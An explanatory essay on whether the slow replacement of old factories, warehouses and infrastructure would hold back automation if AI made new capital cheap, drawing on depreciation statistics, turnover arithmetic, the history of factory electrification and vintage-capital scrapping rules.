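# Whether the slow replacement of old buildings limits automation when AI makes new physical capital cheap

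## What capital turnover is and why it might limit automation

Capital turnover is the replacement of old buildings, machines and infrastructure with new ones. It is slow because buildings and heavy machinery last for decades. Some people therefore expect the automation of physical work to be slow as well, even if artificial intelligence (AI) makes new factories and machines far cheaper. Others think the age of existing buildings would hardly matter.

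A manufacturer might own a five-storey brick factory from the 1910s and an empty field next to it. Columns stand every few metres on each floor, parts travel between floors in goods lifts, and the upper floors cannot carry heavy machines. Human workers cope with this, but an automated production line would work better on one large level floor. The manufacturer may well decide that refitting the old building is not worth the money. If automation has to wait until the building is due for replacement, it could be delayed by thirty years.

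The manufacturer could also build an automated factory in the field beside the old one, which would keep running during construction. If the new plant is worth as much as the old one, half of the firm's capital is new on the day it opens, without any demolition. If it is worth three times as much, three quarters is new.

Many firms have no field to build on. Others have one but lack permission to build, or have permission but wait a long time for a grid connection. Much of the dispute about turnover is about how often firms would face these obstacles and how long they would be delayed.

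### Stocks, investment and depreciation

The capital stock is all the buildings, infrastructure and machines in productive use at a given time. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, tracks it. BEA's *Fixed Assets by Type* defines a fixed asset as anything that producers use for a year or more to make goods or services, including software and songs. The dispute about turnover concerns the two physical classes, which are structures (buildings and other works that stay in place) and equipment (machines and vehicles).

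Gross investment is all the new capital installed in a year, whether it replaces old capital or adds to the stock. Depreciation is the value that capital loses each year through wear and obsolescence. BEA measures it by how the price of each type of asset falls with age, apart from inflation, using second-hand sales where it can. For most assets it assumes a constant rate, so a factory building loses the same fraction of its remaining value every year.

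That percentage depends on the service life, which is the number of years for which BEA expects an asset of that type to stay in use. BEA divides a "declining-balance rate", a number that describes how heavily the loss of value falls in the early years, by the service life. For factory buildings the sum is 0.9747 divided by 31 years, or 3.14% a year. Some other examples from the same BEA table:

| Asset | Depreciation per year | Service life (years) |
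|---|---|---|
| Factory buildings | 3.1% | 31 |
| Office buildings | 2.5% | 36 |
| Commercial warehouses | 2.2% | 40 |
| Electric power structures | 2.1% | 45 |
| Highways and streets | 2.0% | 45 |
| Electrical transmission and distribution equipment | 5.0% | 33 |
| Metalworking machinery in primary metals | 7.3% | 27 |
| Metalworking machinery in motor vehicles | 14.0% | 14 |
| Construction machinery, except tractors | 15.5% | 10 |

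Most structures lose 2% to 3% of their value a year. Equipment varies much more. BEA assumes that metalworking machines last 14 years in a car plant but 27 years in a steelworks, nearly as long as the building around them. So slow turnover is partly due to heavy machinery, and electrical equipment turns over even more slowly.

Across the US private economy, nonresidential structures depreciate much more slowly than equipment. Private owners held $21.2 trillion of these structures at the end of 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Nonresidential Structures, Current Cost Basis, Level*. Depreciation during 2025 was $633 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumption of Fixed Capital, Nonresidential Structures*, or 3.0% of that stock. Equipment depreciated by $1.35 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumption of Fixed Capital, Nonresidential Equipment*, or 14.5% of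 the $9.3 trillion opening stock in BEA's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*.

These rates are less precise than they look. BEA takes its service lives for factories and most other commercial buildings from US Treasury studies of the 1960s and 1970s, and it holds most of them constant over time. Canadian estimates from more recent sales of used buildings are higher, at 6% to 8% a year, partly because they account for owners' spending on improvements. A 3% rate is therefore a cautious choice for testing whether turnover is a serious obstacle, because it makes the old stock last longer.

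Gross investment in private nonresidential structures was $893 billion in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Gross Fixed Investment, Nonresidential Structures*. That is 4.2% of the opening stock. About seven dollars in every ten only made up for depreciation, and the remaining $260 billion enlarged the stock by 1.2%. (The recorded value of the stock rose by a good deal more, $856 billion, but most of that was higher prices for the same structures.)

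### How fast the old share falls

A short calculation shows what these rates imply. Let K be the value of the whole capital stock on the day that cheap automated capital becomes available. On that day all of it is old. If old capital loses value at a steady rate d, what remains of it after t years is K × e^(−dt), where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Meanwhile investment makes the total stock, old and new together, grow at a rate g, so that after t years it is worth K × e^(gt). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the share of the stock that is still old:

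old share after t years = e^(−(g + d)t)

Setting that share to one half and solving for t gives the time it takes for old capital to fall to half of the total:

halving time = ln 2 / (g + d), or about 0.693 / (g + d)

Each year, gross investment has to replace the capital lost to depreciation, d, and add the growth, g, so g + d is gross investment as a fraction of the existing stock. For American structures in 2025, it was the 4.2% above, which gives a halving time of about 16 years.

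Three cases show how much depends on growth. All of them use a depreciation rate of 3%.

| Growth of the total stock | Halving time | Old share after 10 years | Gross investment needed each year, as a share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 years | 74% | 3% |
| 3% a year | 12 years | 55% | 6% |
| 59% a year | 1.1 years | 0.2% | 62% |

The 59% comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which estimates the fastest growth a fully automated economy could sustain if it reinvested all of its output. The rate is continuously compounded, so a stock growing at that pace would be about 80% larger after one year. No national economy has ever grown at close to this rate, and the table includes it as a conditional case. The other two rows are within ordinary experience.

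With no growth, new capital comes in only as old capital is retired, and the people who expect a wait of decades are right. With growth of 59%, the old share falls to one half after 1.1 years, mostly because the total has nearly doubled. The old capital itself has lost only about 3% of its value. In the example of the factory and the field, the old mill is still running at close to its old value, and there is another plant of the same size next door.

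The assumed depreciation rate, and therefore exactly how long buildings last, also matters little when growth is high. Raising d from 3% to 7%, in line with the Canadian estimates, cuts the halving time from 23 years to 10 with no growth, but only from 1.12 years to 1.05 at 59% growth. Even with no depreciation, old capital would fall to half of the total in 1.2 years at that growth rate.

The difficulty is now the rate of investment required, shown in the last column of the table. To grow at 59% a year, an economy would have to install new capital each year equal to 62% of its existing stock. For American structures in 2025, the figure was 4.2%, about one-fifteenth of that. The formula takes the growth rate g as given, so it doesn't show whether an economy could invest on that scale or how long it would take to reach that level.

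### Value, standing buildings and bottlenecks

The table shows shares of value, not the number of buildings still standing. A factory building that depreciates at BEA's rate still has about 37% of its original value after 31 years, its full assumed service life, because the rate describes a group of buildings, some of which owners demolish early while others stay in use much longer. A building can also be worth very little and still occupy a site that somebody else needs. When the old share falls to 0.2%, the streets may look much as they did before, with a great deal of new plant built elsewhere.

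Refitting makes old and new capital even harder to separate. American statistics on construction spending include additions, renovations and new electrical systems as well as new buildings. If the manufacturer strips out the brick factory, rewires it and strengthens the floors, most of that spending counts as new capital, even though the building is old.

Depreciation would not stay at 3% either. It includes obsolescence, and cheap automated plant would make a lot of existing plant obsolete, much as fibre-optic cable did to copper telephone networks. The fall in an old factory's price would depend on whether its owner could still cover the running costs, since the usual rule is to retire old plant once its running cost per unit exceeds the full cost per unit of new plant, including capital. A sudden loss of value would increase measured turnover even if no buildings were demolished.

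A more serious weakness is that the formula treats a dollar of old capital and a dollar of new capital as interchangeable. This can make it overstate or understate how much old capital limits output. If an automated plant produces three times as much per dollar of capital as the old mill, the old mill's share of output falls much faster than its share of value. On the other hand, the new plant needs roads, water mains, a port and a substation, most of them old. These may be a tiny share of the capital stock and still limit everything that depends on them. For example, a bridge that is too weak for the lorries carrying steel to the new site still blocks them after 59% growth has made it a negligible fraction of national wealth.

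The formula also combines structures and equipment, which turn over at very different speeds. At a depreciation rate of 14.5%, old equipment would fall to half of the equipment stock in under five years, even if the stock didn't grow. Many robots are equipment that can be installed in existing buildings. Turnover could therefore delay automation by decades only if the obstacle were buildings or the longest-lived machinery, because ordinary equipment is replaced within a few investment cycles.

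### What "cheap new capital" assumes

The fast case depends on full automation, the assumption that AI and robots can do all the work that production needs at competitive cost. Much of the price of a factory today goes on wages for the people who build it and the people who make its steel and machines. Its owner then pays more wages to run it. Replacing all this labour with machines would make new factories much cheaper to build and operate, though they would still need materials, energy, land and time.

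The saving on running costs probably matters more for growth. In a country near full employment, a second set of factories would be of limited use because nobody would be available to staff it. If machines staff it, the capital stock can grow much faster than the population.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a robot replacing human labour at $30 an hour and working almost around the clock would do about $260,000 worth of work a year. If its body cost $30,000, it would pay for itself in roughly six weeks. That price assumes mass production. According to the essay, humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and current models may lack the dexterity and intelligence for the work. The essay predicts that advanced AI will solve those problems in a straightforward way, and the growth figures depend on that forecast.

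As of December 2026, robots are a long way from doing all physical work. Audi's humanoids, which pick parts from bins and arrange them in the order assembly stations need, are still a proof of concept, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026). BMW, Hyundai and Tesla also have humanoids at work in their plants, but Loupia (2026), in *Les robots humanoïdes dans les usines automobiles*, found several economists and robotics researchers doubtful about the promised efficiency gains. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), a company testing robots in Chinese garment factories says that they separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time, for a single type of product and fabric. Unfamiliar places are harder. The Californian company Figure says its robots completed 56% of trials of household tasks in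 30 homes that were new to them, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). A version without Figure's training data on human behaviour completed only 9%, so there is real progress, but a 56% success rate is still too low for a factory.

Manufacturers are nevertheless adding capacity. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou, where it plans to raise output to more than 10,000 robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). Makers worldwide shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first three quarters of the year, according to a Counterpoint Research count cited in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the latest growth, so it is weak evidence that the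 robots are ready for industrial work.

### Three claims to test

There are three competing claims about what would happen to the old capital stock, and what would set the pace, if full automation arrived.

The first claim is that turnover sets the pace of automation. On this view, most physical work will stay as it is until the buildings and heavy plant around it are replaced, so automation will spread at about 3% a year, the rate at which structures depreciate. This is true only if something stops firms from building on empty land. Perhaps the good sites are all taken, or new plant is useless without changes to the old infrastructure around it. Something must also stop robots from working in the old buildings, but a humanoid robot that could do a factory worker's job could presumably do it on the third floor of an old brick factory.

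The second claim is that turnover is irrelevant because firms would add new automated capacity without first retiring the old. Old factories would keep producing as long as they covered their running costs, and some of their output would go into building the new ones. The third row of the table is based on this reasoning. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument's weak point is the growth rate, which still needs to be explained.

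The third claim is that something else is the binding constraint, meaning that loosening it would speed things up and loosening the others would not. The candidates include land, building permits, materials, energy, specialised equipment and construction time. Arora (2026), the director of BEA, describes current worries that a lack of factories or equipment in semiconductors and electric power may be limiting American output. Both worries are about having too little new capital, rather than about old capital being in the way. Arora also recalls that during the shale boom some people wrongly predicted that a shortage of equipment such as fracking pumps would hold back American oil production. The United States has been the world's largest crude producer since 2018. But pumps are quicker to make than power stations, so the episode is only mild evidence about the harder cases.

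The second and third claims can both be true, since firms might be free to build beside old buildings but only able to build slowly. The first and third are easier to confuse, because an old building on the only suitable site is both a turnover problem and a land problem. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if the old building burned down. The manufacturer with the field would lose a working factory and wouldn't get an automated one any sooner, while a competitor whose site is surrounded by streets might gain a place to build.

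## Electrified factories and the case that old plant slows new technology

People who expect old buildings to slow automation usually point to the electrification of factories. American manufacturers probably first drove machines with electric motors in 1883. Electricity did not supply half of the power for factory machinery until shortly before 1920, and productivity did not jump until the decade after that. For much of this time, manufacturers kept using plants designed for steam and water power, and the layout of these plants limited the gains from electricity.

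The economic historian Paul David made the episode famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). At the time, economists were puzzled that computers had spread widely with little visible effect on productivity. David answered that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but according to a History News Network account of David's argument, even a careful observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

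### How shafts and belts shaped the factory

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how one large engine usually drove the machines in a steam-powered factory. The engine turned iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts passed through holes in the ceilings to take power to the floors above. More belts ran from the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and from those down to the machines.

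Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work followed, so half-finished goods often had to double back through the building. Roofs and ceilings had to carry the shafts. The belts blocked the light and left no room for overhead cranes in most of the factory. All the shafts turned from morning until night, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a room or the whole factory.

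Friction was the other problem. Turning the shafts alone used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power, according to estimates from the time. Longer shafts wasted more power, so manufacturers kept the machines close to the engine by stacking them on several floors around it.

### From one motor per factory to one motor per machine

At first, manufacturers put an electric motor where the steam engine had been. The Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, took this approach in the 1890s, using electricity from a dam upriver. Its motors stood in the basement near the old engines. One motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts, so the factory floor worked as before.

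"Group drive", which spread from the 1890s, gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Owners could shut down one department while another worked late, and could point the shafts in different directions. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive from one engine.

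Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But energy made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost, and few owners would rebuild a factory for that.

The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Without shafts, a manufacturer could arrange machines in the order of the work, bring in cranes and put skylights in the roof. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, emphasise that this made possible the single-storey factory, where materials moved in a line from one end to the other. The building could also be lighter and cheaper, because its walls and roof no longer had to support the shafting.

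An owner with a narrow four-storey mill could install electric motors but could not turn the mill into one long floor. This limit is central to the case for turnover, but the case is slightly overstated because some of the gains were available in old buildings. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area after it changed to unit drive. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers.

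### The productivity jump of the 1920s

For about three decades before 1919, total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to the combined input of capital and labour) grew by less than 1% a year. According to David and Wright, it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over that decade, by Devine's figures, manufacturing output rose by 64%, while hours worked fell by 5% and capital input rose by only 8%.

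Electricity was not the only cause of the productivity growth. David and Wright also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of the productivity growth. But *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth*, by Ristuccia and Solomou, compares the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and finds no general productivity boost from the spread of electric power.

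National figures cannot settle this, since so much else changed at the same time. Damron has better evidence from annual reports on individual North Carolina factories between 1905 and 1926. Cotton mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10% compared with mills that did not. The comparison follows the same mills over time, so the gain isn't simply due to well-run mills being more likely to electrify.

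Mills that used only electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without electricity. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water power produced about 1% more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The mills may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the view that old power systems hindered the new one.

### Why owners kept serviceable plant

David and Wright argue that factories were slow to electrify before the 1920s largely because replacing serviceable plant did not pay. A working steam mill only had to cover its running costs, while a new electric one had to cover its construction cost too. Electrifying was a much easier choice for a manufacturer who needed a new building anyway.

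If this explanation is right, new plants should have electrified before old ones, and old plants with very low running costs should have switched last. Damron finds both patterns. Electricity became the main power source for new cotton mills before it did for mills as a whole, and after 1915 new mills overwhelmingly opened with it. Among existing mills, those with waterwheels were less likely to switch than those with steam engines. A waterwheel costs very little to run once built, so its owner had less to gain from switching.

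Of the 136 mills that entered the industry after 1919, nineteen did not use electricity. Three of these had bought an existing factory instead of building one, and five were in towns with no electrified mills, which suggests that those five had no access to electricity.

New layouts therefore appeared first where firms were building new factories. David found that fast-growing industries, such as tobacco, metal products, transport equipment and electrical machinery, had the most opportunity to build electrified plants before the First World War. Many early adopters of group drive were firms that had chosen sites near water power, including the country's largest nut and bolt factory, near Niagara Falls. The cotton industry was expanding in the South, while New England had the older mills. In 1929, purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills and 41% in Massachusetts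 mills.

The earlier change from water to steam followed a similar course. In *Gaining Steam*, Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) found that new mills accounted for most of the adoption of steam and that few existing mills switched. A 2024 version of the paper, which used census records of lumber and flour mills from 1850 to 1880, attributed the reluctance mainly to sunk costs, money owners had already spent and could not recover by switching. Many small new mills also opened with waterwheels because steam engines were expensive to install, and their owners were then locked in too. Even a steady supply of new firms did not make the change quick, because some of them were still investing in the old technology.

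### How much of the delay came from old plant

Old plant clearly slowed electrification, but it cannot account for most of the forty years. By Devine's figures, the capital input of American manufacturing more than tripled between 1899 and 1919, growing nearly 6% a year. Even if none of the capital of 1899 had worn out, more than two thirds of the 1919 total would have been less than twenty years old, so manufacturers had plenty of opportunities to build electrified factories. Yet unit drive was still not the usual form of electric drive.

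The capacity of the engines and motors driving machinery gives more detail. The last two columns below combine Devine's totals with each year's electric share.

| Year | Total capacity (million horsepower) | Electric share | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Steam, water and other direct drive (million horsepower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9.9 | under 5% | under 0.5 | about 9.4 |
| 1909 | 18.6 | 25% | 4.6 | 13.9 |
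| 1919 | 29.4 | 53% | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| 1929 | 43.2 | 78% | 33.7 | 9.5 |

Between 1899 and 1909, about half of the increase in capacity was still in steam, water and other direct drive. Manufacturers were choosing the old technology for new investment, which a reluctance to scrap old equipment cannot explain. Over the next ten years, total capacity in the older kinds of drive hardly changed, and electric motors accounted for all of the net growth. In effect, industry as a whole was adding new capacity without first retiring the old. The older capacity only began to shrink in the 1920s, when it fell by nearly a third.

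(The electric share somewhat exaggerates the change. Unit drive needs five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines, because each motor has to handle its own machine's heaviest load. The figures for older kinds of drive do not have this problem.)

Early in the period, even new plants often used steam, so the slow replacement of old plants can't explain why electrification was slow then. It can explain the later delay, when new plants were electric and old ones lagged behind.

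### Power supply, machines and know-how

One explanation is that electricity was often expensive or unavailable. In the 1890s, a large factory could usually drive its machines more cheaply with its own steam engine. As late as 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in manufacturing ran on electricity factories generated themselves. Long-distance transmission and large steam turbines then made purchased power much cheaper, and by 1919 utilities powered 57% of motor capacity.

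*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compares industries that used a lot of power with industries that used little, in large urban counties near to and far from early hydroelectric plants. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, productivity was already growing faster in the power-intensive industries by 1900. By 1920, the additional gain was about 10% for an industry in the top quarter for energy use compared with one in the bottom quarter. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the power-intensive industries were also using more capital per worker, and their mix of jobs had changed.

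This is strong evidence that factories do not always need decades to reorganise. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the gains arrived slowly across the country as a whole but quickly wherever power was cheap. Their data cover whole industries within counties, however, so they do not show whether old factories changed or new ones replaced them. The difference may not matter much for the pace of change in the economy as a whole.

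The machines also had to change. In 1901 most machine tools still had pulleys for belts and did not connect directly to a motor. Several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their models by 1904, but engineers wanted a complete redesign. A 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Even a new factory could not get the full benefit of unit drive until suitable machines were on sale.

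Manufacturers also had to learn to use the new technology. *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* (Atkeson and Kehoe, 2007) models how a technology spreads through manufacturing while plants learn to use it. With the speed of learning based on data about the life cycle of American plants, the model reproduces the main features of the slow transition after electrification. It produces a similar delay in other transitions only if people have already built up a great deal of knowledge about the old technology. A manufacturer with long experience of steam-driven production has more to lose by changing than one with little experience. Because the result is about knowledge, it provides little evidence about how long old buildings themselves delayed the transition.

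Britain offers a rough test of whether old plant slows new technology. In the 1920s it had many older factories, struggling exports and no national electricity grid. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the grid was built between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British manufacturing was about as electrified as American manufacturing. David and Wright suggest that Britain could move quickly because it was copying a mature technology and could avoid the pioneers' mistakes. Japan's transition was even more complete by 1930, but its case is harder to interpret because it was still mechanising many workshops and had less steam-driven plant to replace.

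On this evidence, old plant delayed the firms that owned it, but it is a much weaker explanation for the pace of electrification across the whole economy. Cheap power and knowledge of how to use it seem to have mattered more. Nobody has worked out precisely how much of the forty years each cause accounts for, and the causes overlapped. For instance, a manufacturer who could not buy power in 1905 might build a steam-driven mill and then keep it until 1930.

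### The argument applied to AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use electrification to argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower spread of useful applications. In their account, factories had to change their layout to benefit from electricity, but also had to reorganise work, find new ways to control production and change how they hired and trained people. One industry after another had to work out much of this by experiment. Their argument is therefore mainly about organisations, and would largely hold even if every factory were new.

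The roboticist Rodney Brooks puts more weight on physical capital. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he argues that capital costs keep hardware in service long after something better is available. For example, the US Air Force was still flying B-52 bombers built in the early 1960s and expected to keep them until at least 2040. Brooks had also often seen decades-old equipment in working factories.

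Brooks also gives the example of programmable logic controllers, which many factories use. These computers date from the late 1960s and were designed to replace banks of electrical relays. Engineers still program them as if they were wiring up relays, and Tesla was recruiting technicians with this skill for its car plant in California. Old practices can evidently persist in modern plants with new equipment because people know them and they work, so replacing the building would not get rid of them.

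Neither argument shows that old plant must wear out before new automated capacity can be built. The Air Force still flies the B-52 but has bought other aircraft as well. An old factory can likewise stay in use for fifty years while newer ones produce most of the output.

### What would be different under full automation

The comparison with electrification is also limited because full automation would make new factories much cheaper than they were in 1910 and make capital grow faster. American manufacturing took about twenty years to triple its capital, then added very little in the 1920s. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives 59% a year, continuously compounded, as the maximum growth rate for a fully automated economy. Capital would triple in just under two years at that rate (ln 3 / 0.59 is about 1.9), so keeping every old factory would make little difference to the total.

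Learning might not speed up by as much, because engineers would still have to build new kinds of factory, find out what went wrong and try again. Binder, who has estimated how fast an automated industry could grow, replies that AI workers would spread more like skilled recruits than like machines. A firm doesn't redesign its factory before hiring an experienced machinist, who uses the existing tools and learns the local routines from colleagues.

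The argument that firms adopt new technology slowly because they would lose their existing know-how is much weaker if AI can do a worker's whole job. A robot that takes over a machinist's work leaves the production process as it was, so the firm keeps what it knows. Electric motors required factories to reorganise but could not help them do it, whereas a capable AI system could plan a new layout. A company could also copy what one system had learned to thousands of others. Current robots are well short of this. As long as they need special fixtures, simplified tasks or engineers on hand, firms will adopt them much more as they adopt machines than as they hire workers, and the history of electrification will be a better guide to how they spread.

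Even capable robots would not turn an old building into a good automated factory, because a robot on the third floor would still have to wait for the goods lift. If most of the gain from automation comes from doing existing jobs more cheaply, factories in old buildings will get most of it. If it comes from layouts that no human workforce could use, with machines packed close together and no aisles or lighting for people, they will miss out, much as the partly electrified cotton mills did.

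Electrification also illustrates the risk of investing shortly before a technological change. A company that opens a conventional factory a year or two before full automation would be in a similar position to the small millers who installed waterwheels while steam was getting cheaper. Its building would be designed around human workers, but because it would be nearly new and the construction money already spent, the company might have good reason to keep running it for decades.

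## When owners keep, convert or demolish old buildings

A company that opens a conventional factory just before full automation may have good reason to keep it for decades. Vintage capital theory, which economists developed around 1960, explains when it would. A factory's vintage is the year it was built. In vintage models, the building and its machines embody the technology chosen at construction, and the owner can change very little afterwards, so factories of many ages and with very different costs operate at the same time.

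Simpler growth models treat capital as malleable, as Escribá-Pérez, Murgui-García and Ruiz-Tamarit (2023) point out in *Endogenous capital stock and depreciation in the United States*. In these models, an extra old machine adds as much to output as an extra new one. In a vintage model, by contrast, an invention raises output only once somebody invests in plant that uses it.

One influential version is called "putty-clay". Leif Johansen, Robert Solow and Edmund Phelps developed it between 1959 and 1963, according to *Putty-Clay Capital and an Index of Capital per Hour* (Lasky, 2005), a working paper from the US Congressional Budget Office. Before ordering new plant, a business can choose among many combinations of capital and labour, as if shaping putty. Once the plant is in place, the combination is fixed, like fired clay. A firm planning a warehouse might choose between twenty workers with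 forklifts and five workers with automated cranes, but it can't easily switch after it has laid out the aisles and bolted down the racks. Lasky adds that estimates of how investment responds to the cost of capital fit this assumption better than the alternative, in which firms can change the mix at any time.

This limit would constrain humanoid robots less, because a robot that could drive a forklift could take over a worker's job without any change to the aisles.

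### The scrapping rule

Under the usual rule, which the Australian economist W. E. G. Salter gave in 1960, an owner retires old plant when its running cost per unit exceeds the full cost per unit of new plant, including capital. Running costs are wages, energy, repairs and anything else the owner would stop paying if the plant closed.

The original cost of a plant doesn't affect whether it is worth running, because the owner can't recover that money by closing it. An unpaid construction loan doesn't matter either, since the owner owes it whether or not the plant stays open. So an old plant, like the steam-driven mills, can be worse than a new one in every respect and still be worth running.

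In a competitive industry, the rule works through prices. Firms keep building new plant as long as the price covers the full cost of producing there, and their extra output pushes the price down to about that level. Owners of old plant can't charge more than their competitors, so they lose money on every unit once the price falls below their running cost.

In the early models, the usual reason for closure is that wages rise. Pyatt (1973), in *Investment Decisions in Vintage Models*, shows how to work out a plant's life from two numbers. One is s, the share of revenue (after paying for materials) that goes on wages when the plant opens. The other is w, the yearly rate at which wages rise relative to the price of the product:

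life of plant = ln(1/s) / w

If wages start at 60% of revenue and rise by 2% a year, they equal revenue after about 26 years, and the plant closes. If they rise by 4% a year, it closes after 13.

The formula only works if labour keeps getting more expensive. If machines can instead do the same jobs in the same plant for a little less each year, the owner's margin grows and the plant can run until it wears out, unless the price of the product falls even faster. Automation could lower both operating costs and product prices, so the theory alone doesn't show whether old plants would close sooner or later than they do now.

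Real firms don't follow the rule exactly. If they always idled their least productive plants first, average productivity would tend to rise in recessions, when many plants are idle, but Lasky points out that it tends to rise in booms. The rule is probably a better guide to which plants close for good over a decade or two than to which ones a firm idles in a bad year.

### A warehouse with and without robots

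In a hypothetical example, an old warehouse costs $10 per pallet to run, including $7 in wages. A new automated warehouse would cost $2 per pallet to run, plus $5 in capital charges, which are the yearly cost of financing the building and its equipment divided by the number of pallets handled that year. The new warehouse's full cost of $7 is less than the $10 it takes to run the old one, so the old one closes.

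If robots can do all the work in the old building for $1.50 a pallet, its running cost falls to $4.50 and it stays open. But if cheap machine labour also lowers construction costs enough to cut the new building's capital charge to $1.50, the new building's full cost is $3.50 and the old one closes.

| | Running cost of old building | Full cost of new building | Old building |
|---|---|---|---|
| People work in the old building | $10.00 | $7.00 | Closes |
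| Robots work in the old building | $4.50 | $7.00 | Stays open |
| Robots work in the old building, and construction is cheap | $4.50 | $3.50 | Closes |

Cheap AI lowers the cost of running old buildings as well as the cost of putting up new ones, so it encourages owners both to keep old buildings and to replace them. With these figures, the old warehouse closes if the capital charge on a new one is less than $1 plus the cost of robots in the old one. The $1 is the old building's extra cost for everything except labour, such as heating and wasted space.

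Cheap robots would probably arrive before cheap buildings. A factory can make robots in large numbers and a lorry can deliver them, whereas a new warehouse needs a site, concrete, steel and months of work. An old warehouse might therefore fill up with robots and make good money for several years before losing out to a new building. Its work would be automated during those years, which counts against the view that automation has to wait for old buildings to be replaced.

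Some savings are available only in new buildings. Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* that a company without human workers needs no offices for its managers, no driver's cabs in its vehicles and no payroll system. The owner of the old warehouse can cancel the payroll system but can't save the money already spent on the offices.

Even in the last row of the table, the old warehouse wouldn't close as soon as new ones became cheaper. The price of storage would stay up until firms had built enough new warehouses to bring it down. If demand is growing quickly, that could take years, and the old building would earn money throughout. Firms could build the new warehouses first, and the old one would close afterward.

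### Interest rates and falling prices

The $5 capital charge depends heavily on the interest rate. Lasky gives a formula for the cost of capital, and without its adjustment for expected productivity growth it is:

yearly capital charge = P × r / (1 − e^(−rS))

Here P is the purchase price, r is the interest rate after inflation and S is the service life in years. At a rate of 5% and a life of 30 years, a charge of $5 a pallet corresponds to a purchase price of about $78 for each pallet the new warehouse can handle in a year. If the interest rate rises to 10%, the charge on the same building rises to $8.18. The full cost is then $10.18 a pallet, slightly more than the cost of running the old warehouse with human workers, so the old warehouse would stay open even without robots.

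Very fast growth could therefore keep old buildings in use. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder puts the maximum growth rate of a fully automated economy at 53% to 79% a year, depending on the assumptions. If investors could earn 60% a year by building more factories, they would expect a similar return from a warehouse, so the capital charge on the $78 building would be about $47 a pallet. A new warehouse would have to be about 95% cheaper to build to compete with an old one where robots had cut the running cost to $4.50. Automated construction might achieve part of that reduction, but with growth that fast, almost any building with a sound roof would be worth using.

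Falling prices have the opposite effect. An old warehouse with robots earns $2.50 a pallet while the price is $7, but loses 50 cents a pallet if the price falls to $4. The loss is the same whether the price fell because new warehouses were cheap or because customers needed less storage. Once built, a new automated warehouse would keep running at any price above $2, since the money for its construction would already be spent. If firms built too many of these, the old warehouses would close first.

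Owners can also keep a building open while letting it run down. In Escribá-Pérez and colleagues' model, firms influence how fast their capital wears out by spending more or less on maintenance. An owner who expects to close in five years, for example, can patch the roof instead of replacing it.

National statistics would be slow to show a wave of closures. Escribá-Pérez and colleagues say that BEA's depreciation rates account only for expected obsolescence, so they instead estimate the value of capital from market prices and profitability. After a sudden advance in automation, the official capital stock could include a large amount of buildings and equipment that owners had already abandoned.

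### When the site is worth more than the building

Closing a building and demolishing it are separate decisions. An owner demolishes a building when the site's value in a new use, minus the cost of demolition, exceeds the value of the property as it stands.

Suppose the old warehouse with robots handles 100,000 pallets a year and earns $2.50 on each. That $250,000 a year is worth $5 million at an interest rate of 5% if the income lasts indefinitely. A developer offers $6 million for the cleared site. If demolition costs $500,000, the owner would net $5.5 million and so demolishes the warehouse even though it is profitable. If asbestos in the walls raises the cost of demolition to $1.5 million, the owner would net only $4.5 million and so keeps the warehouse.

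Conversely, a warehouse may lose money on every pallet and still be left standing, because if nobody wants the site, the owner's cheapest option is to lock it up. Many old industrial buildings are in this position, and they don't prevent anyone from building elsewhere.

How much demolition cheap construction causes depends on how scarce land is. If a finished building would sell for $20 million and costs $14 million to put up, a developer can pay up to $6 million for the site. If robots cut the construction cost to $8 million, the developer can pay up to $12 million, and many more old buildings are worth demolishing. This assumes that the finished building still sells for $20 million. Where there is plenty of vacant land, other developers will build too, and the price will fall until buyers get most of the saving. Cheap construction should therefore lead to a lot of demolition in crowded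 cities, while in most other places new buildings should go up alongside the old ones.

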